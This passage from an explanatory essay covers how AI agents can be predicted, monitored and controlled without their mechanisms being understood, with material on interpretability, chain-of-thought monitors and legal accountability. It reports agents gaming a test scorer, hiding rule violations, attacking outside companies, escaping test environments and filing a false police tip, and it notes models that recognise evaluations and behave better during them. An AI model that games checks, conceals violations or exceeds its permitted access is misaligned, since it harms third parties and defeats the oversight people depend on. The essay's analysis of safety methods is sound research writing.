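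Carlsmith acknowledged a known weakness in rules of this kind. If developers forbid some ways of reaching a goal, a system that still pursues the goal will look for the nearest way they did not forbid. The July agents did something even worse. ExploitGym's instructions forbade other routes to the flag, but the agents used that rule mainly to predict what the scorer would punish, and then looked for ways to hide the violation. If the agents did refuse to trick people, that refusal is closer to what Carlsmith hopes for, but it did not protect Hugging Face.

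The incident does not confirm Yudkowsky and Soares's account either. Carlsmith had said that no AI had yet reasoned that its values differ from ours and that it should therefore take over. According to METR, the agents' reasoning was about passing a test. Astral Codex Ten cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as these agents did, and a *rogue AI* that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control.

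However, the incident weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism. He thought that systems somewhat more capable than those of 2025, and no worse behaved, might well be safe enough to help solve the remaining problems. But the same fault can do more harm in a more capable system. A less capable model that tried to cheat on ExploitGym might have produced only an invalid test score, while these agents took control of parts of another company's systems.

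## What can be predicted and controlled when the mechanism is not human

Nobody knew the internal steps by which OpenAI's agents decided to attack Hugging Face, but someone who knew what the agents were trying to achieve could have predicted much of the attack. We often predict people this way. If a colleague puts on a coat and picks up an umbrella, we don't need to know anything about her nerve cells to expect her to go outside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it wants and probably believes, and predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if its beliefs were true.

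Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with predicting a system from its physics or from its design. For a pocket calculator, that means using the physics of its circuits or the fact that its makers designed it to add. Design helps less with a trained network because nobody designed the procedure it follows. A developer can do something like physical prediction by running a copy of the network on the same input and seeing what it does. But an agent's inputs depend on how the world responds to its earlier actions, and nobody knows those responses in advance.

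The intentional stance appeals to people who study AI because it makes no claim about mechanism. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description can help us predict how bears will react to a changing climate, whether or not anything in a bear's head resembles that belief.

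### Foreseeing the win without the moves

When Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tried to write about a character far more intelligent than any human, he could not work out what the character would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the same point about prediction using chess. If you could predict exactly where a much stronger player would move, you could make those moves yourself and be just as strong. Yet you can confidently predict that the stronger player will beat you, much as a spectator could have bet on AlphaGo to win without foreseeing move 37.

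Both kinds of prediction require knowing the system's goal. In chess, the rules specify it. Developers of a trained network know what they rewarded, which is not quite the same as knowing its goal, and the goal can remain unclear even after the network has acted. METR and OpenAI investigated the same attack on Hugging Face and described its motive differently. The observer also has to specify the goal before seeing the behaviour, since almost any behaviour is rational for an agent that wanted exactly that result.

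There is some evidence that language models have preferences steady enough for this. Pierucci and colleagues cite Mazeika and others, who found considerable consistency across model choices they had sampled separately. Mazeika and others described these choices with a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a single score. Pierucci and colleagues add that such a function can summarise a model's choices without corresponding to anything inside the model that produces them.

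These predictions also work only if the system is reliably competent. Someone taking the intentional stance towards KataGo would expect it to protect a large group of its stones, and would be wrong whenever an opponent used the ring attack. We can predict that the stronger player will win only in the kinds of position where that player is stronger.

The agent's beliefs can be as hard to establish as its goals. Pierucci and colleagues describe incidents in 2026 in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake let the models reach real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite finding substantial evidence that it was not. If that belief had explained its attacks, making it more obvious that the systems were real should have stopped them, but it didn't reliably do so. Anthropic then warned against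 inferring what the model believed from its chain of thought alone.

Someone can correctly predict that an agent will succeed without knowing what it will do along the way. The owner of a chess program may not care which pieces it sacrifices, but Hugging Face had good reason to care how OpenAI's agents pursued their goal.

### What a record of behaviour can rule out

Bellot and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, calculated how much an observer could deduce if the goal and the competence were not in doubt. They make these assumptions:

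- The agent chooses as if it had a *world model*, an account of what causes what, and takes the decision with the highest expected score according to that model.
- The observer knows what the score measures and has records of the agent's decisions and their results, but cannot see the world model.
- In the environment that the records come from, the world model correctly predicts the results of every available decision. The paper calls this *grounding*.

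The results then hold for any internal mechanism, human or otherwise, as long as a world model can represent the choices it produces.

Their simplest example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients belong to five equally common types, but nobody can observe a patient's type. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work under two possible world models.

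| Type of patient | Blood pressure without the drug | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |
| Recover with A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recover with B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model chooses B for the original patients. Once everyone takes the drug, an AI with model 1 still chooses B, but one with model 2 switches to A. No record of the original patients, however long, can show which model the AI has.

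The two models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4 because those patients already had good blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them. These two types put B 20 percentage points ahead. The other three types make up 60 per cent of patients, and the records don't show how they would respond with good blood pressure. B's overall result could therefore range from 40 points behind, if A cured all of them and B none, to 80 points ahead, if B cured all of them and A none. The AI might believe anything in this range, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

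Now suppose that 90 per cent of the original patients had good blood pressure, and that B's lead among them was still worth 20 points overall. The other 10 per cent could reduce that lead to 10 points at worst, so the AI would certainly choose B. An observer can therefore rule out some decisions if the new conditions were already common in the records. If the dangerous decision is one of these, the observer has a guarantee that the AI won't make it.

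Records from several environments narrow the bounds further. But if the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, and nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. Some of an agent's beliefs also can't be inferred from its behaviour at all, such as whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, which is a common definition of fairness. Any record is compatible with both perfect fairness in this sense and serious unfairness.

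Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions, which widens the bounds. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, and this matches the official measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases where that measure shows a recovery, the worst case for B is 64 points behind instead of 40. If nobody knows how the AI's notion relates to the official measure, nothing can be ruled out from the records. Real language models are probably somewhere between these cases, because training ties their goals to what developers measure, but nobody knows how closely.

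The bounds may be too pessimistic, because they allow every world model that fits the records, including contrived ones that training is unlikely to produce. But it is hard to say what counts as contrived for a system unlike us. Few people would have guessed that an image classifier could recognise cats by differences in brightness too faint to see.

Biologists have a similar problem with animals. In an article in Hindustan Times, Miller, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, recommends that researchers study AI as ethologists study animal behaviour, on the principle that similar behaviour can come from very different minds. People bred dogs to follow our gaze and communicate in ways we understand, so we easily imagine that dogs think as we do. Miller would ask what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it developed, what purpose it serves and how it compares with the behaviour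 of other species. Watching a system can help answer all four questions, but it may not be enough to identify the mechanism.

### Distinctions for which people have no concept

Researchers who could read and understand the medical AI's world model would know which treatment it was going to choose. But Pierucci and colleagues argue that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call *xeno-representations*.

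People can understand some new ideas by combining concepts they already have, so being new is not enough to make an idea a xeno-representation. Anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand what a mermaid would be without having met one. A better candidate is an imaginary feature inside a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. A person might call this "a broken expectation", but the feature would represent something more exact. All the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical.

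Researchers could locate such a feature without understanding it. To locate it, they would show that it appears reliably in the same circumstances and that changing it affects the model's behaviour in a specific way, while an equally large random change does not. They would then repeat the test on new data. After that, they could number the feature and even use it to trigger an alarm. To understand it, they would have to say what it distinguishes. If they couldn't, that might be temporary, since the network that learned modular multiplication also looked much messier until somebody applied the right mathematics.

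Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to argue that a network could make distinctions that humans can't describe. A network with ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A property, such as "the third unit is on", picks out a set of these states, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Most of them have no description much shorter than a list of the states. If activations could take infinitely many values, Cantor's theorem implies that there would be more properties than finite descriptions of any length.

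This shows that such properties exist, but not that any model uses one. A large tray of coins, each showing heads or tails, also has more properties than anyone could describe, even though the coins represent nothing. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the properties they count are arbitrary and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that people cannot grasp.

The infinite version of the argument is even less relevant, because a network's weights determine every distinction it draws, and in a real computer the weights are a finite description of those distinctions. That description may be billions of numbers long, and counting cannot settle the important question of whether there is a shorter one that a person could follow.

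Their point about research methods is stronger. Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as king safety in chess, and look for it inside the network, so it is not surprising that they mostly find human ones. Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's plans instead, and grandmasters could understand some of the concepts they found. But the researchers had kept only concepts they could teach to another network, which may have removed the strangest ones.

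Cooperation between AI agents is a plausible source of xeno-representations, if they develop. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Lee and others in which agents first learned to communicate in human language, then were trained further with rewards only for success at a shared task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to each other.

### What a model can put into words

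Researchers can more easily test how much of its internal activity a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects the chance that the model will write that token, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to separate a general tendency to write "spider", for example, from effects specific to one text.

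The calculation gives each token a characteristic pattern of activations. Only about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at once. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the activity that such small sets of patterns can produce. They named it after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of effects of this kind. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

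The model uses this small part to reason as well as to speak. Gurnee and colleagues asked it to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its pattern was active in the middle layers. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required a similar unspoken step, such swaps made Sonnet 4.5 give the answer that fit the new pattern 70 per cent of the time.

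To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations, the researchers also represented each unspoken step without using the J-space, then split this representation into the parts inside and outside it. The inside part held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

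Much of the model's other work bypasses the J-space. After reading a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

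A model does not need to represent every calculation in a form it can report, which may help explain why an older Claude model could add 36 and 59 by one method and describe another. Longer calculations leave more of a trace inside the model. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order as the calculation passed through the layers.

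Activity outside the J-space can still involve ordinary human concepts. The model used the concept "Spanish" to continue the passage without relying on the J-space. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many that people can express in a phrase.

Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space by its effect on what the model writes, so changing it changes the model's reports partly by design. The results on unspoken reasoning are more informative. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, although Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example with an openly available model.

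The J-space can also reveal things that a model leaves out of its text. In a model trained to write malicious code, it contained the words "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests of other models, it contained "fake" and "fictional", as if the models recognised the tests. Removing those patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that the tests had missed.

### Four ways to rely on a process nobody understands

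People can control a system without understanding it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People must therefore be able to revise their goals, notice what is happening and intervene in time. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of their system must work towards compatible goals. By this definition, people could keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling AI. They could also lose that control if AI disrupted the supply, even if no AI had taken control of anything.

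Institutions have long relied on processes that nobody can follow from start to finish. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) uses the term *Humphreys opacity* for cases where the person responsible cannot follow the steps from an input to a good result in time to act. Governments manage this with specialists, audits and quality control, but the resulting bureaucracies are also hard to understand. Schliesser expects language models to make the problem worse by replacing steps in these organisations that people could follow.

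There are four main ways to rely on an AI system that nobody fully understands.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check the output | A check that is easier or more dependable than producing the answer | Nobody can judge the result, or the harm comes before the check |
| Test the behaviour | Tests that resemble real use | Failures are rare, conditions change, or the system recognises the test |
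| Limit what the system may do | Boundaries that hold | Somebody overlooks a way out, or the work requires wide access |
| Read the internals | A known link between what researchers read and what the system does | Important parts are unreadable, or further training changes the link |

Checking the output works well for mathematical proofs, because Lean can verify a proof no matter how strangely the system found it. But a check covers only what it was designed to check, and much of what people want from AI, such as career advice, can't be checked quickly. An agent's outputs include actions, so somebody has to check them before they take effect, which slows the agent down.

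Testing takes less effort, but it reveals little about rare failures. A system that fails 0.3 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, so a perfect score cannot confidently rule out that failure rate, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. KataGo's opponents chose conditions that its ordinary games had not covered, and a language model may behave better when it recognises a test. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Schoen and others in which a model's reasoning about being evaluated could reduce its covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

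Limits on a system's actions can reduce the damage even when every prediction about the system is wrong. Setting them requires understanding the system's surroundings, but not its internals. OpenAI's isolated agents still communicated through a store of software packages, and the Claude models that were supposed to be in a simulation had real internet access. The more useful a system is, the more benefit is lost by limiting its actions. For example, blocking an assistant from sending email prevents useful messages as well as harmful ones.

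Reading a model's internals could reveal a coming failure before it shows in the model's behaviour. Of the four methods, this is the only one that becomes harder because the mechanism is unlike ours. Once researchers have located a feature, they can use it as a warning sign without understanding it, as long as they keep checking that it still predicts the behaviour. So far they can read only part of what happens in a large model.

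A chain of thought is easier to read than activations. When a monitor flags something suspicious in it, a developer can block the model's response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains why a model might reveal an intention to misbehave in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning can directly penalise a model for showing such an intention in its answer, but it often does not score the reasoning directly.

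A good check on a model's output can make an explanation of its internals unnecessary. An explanation is also not enough by itself, because a hospital that knew exactly how a classifier worked would still have to decide which patients to use it for and who should review its mistakes.

Using several methods together is safer if they fail in different cases. Suppose an output check and an internal monitor each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10 per cent still do.

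### Who is responsible

When all of these methods fail, somebody has to establish what happened and who should answer for it. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems undermine accountability if nobody can monitor them, and that these systems must not become less scrutable as they become more capable. They begin with the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents also attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies.

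The reasoning behind an action can matter, as it does in criminal law. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning they were aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Prosecutors can use direct or circumstantial evidence to show this. An agent's chain of thought can supply similar evidence, though it may be incomplete or misleading. METR had access to agents' written reasoning, so it could report that many of them recognised their attack as unethical.

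Courts cannot read a human defendant's mind either. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that courts infer intent, and sometimes treat it as a fiction, to assign blame and manage risk. Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it, using existing rules such as those that make an employer responsible for an employee's actions.

The law has never required complete transparency, but inferring intent from conduct is easier when the accused is human. A juror who hears that a man wore gloves, cut an alarm wire and carried a crowbar can infer what he intended, because the juror knows how people plan. Such evidence is less reliable for a system that may generalise differently from a person. If we lose access to the system's written reasoning, that evidence is therefore harder to replace than it would be for a human.

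Holding a company responsible also does not set rules for how its AI agents should behave. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so at present saying that they should follow the law makes no more sense than saying that cows should. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and propose that developers design agents to refuse such actions.

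If a company's liability depends on what it could have foreseen, an agent's unreadable reasoning could protect the company, because the company could say it had no warning. Lawmakers could remove this excuse by making companies liable for their agents' actions regardless of what they knew. Engineers would still need to find out why an agent broke the law before they could prevent the next one from doing the same.
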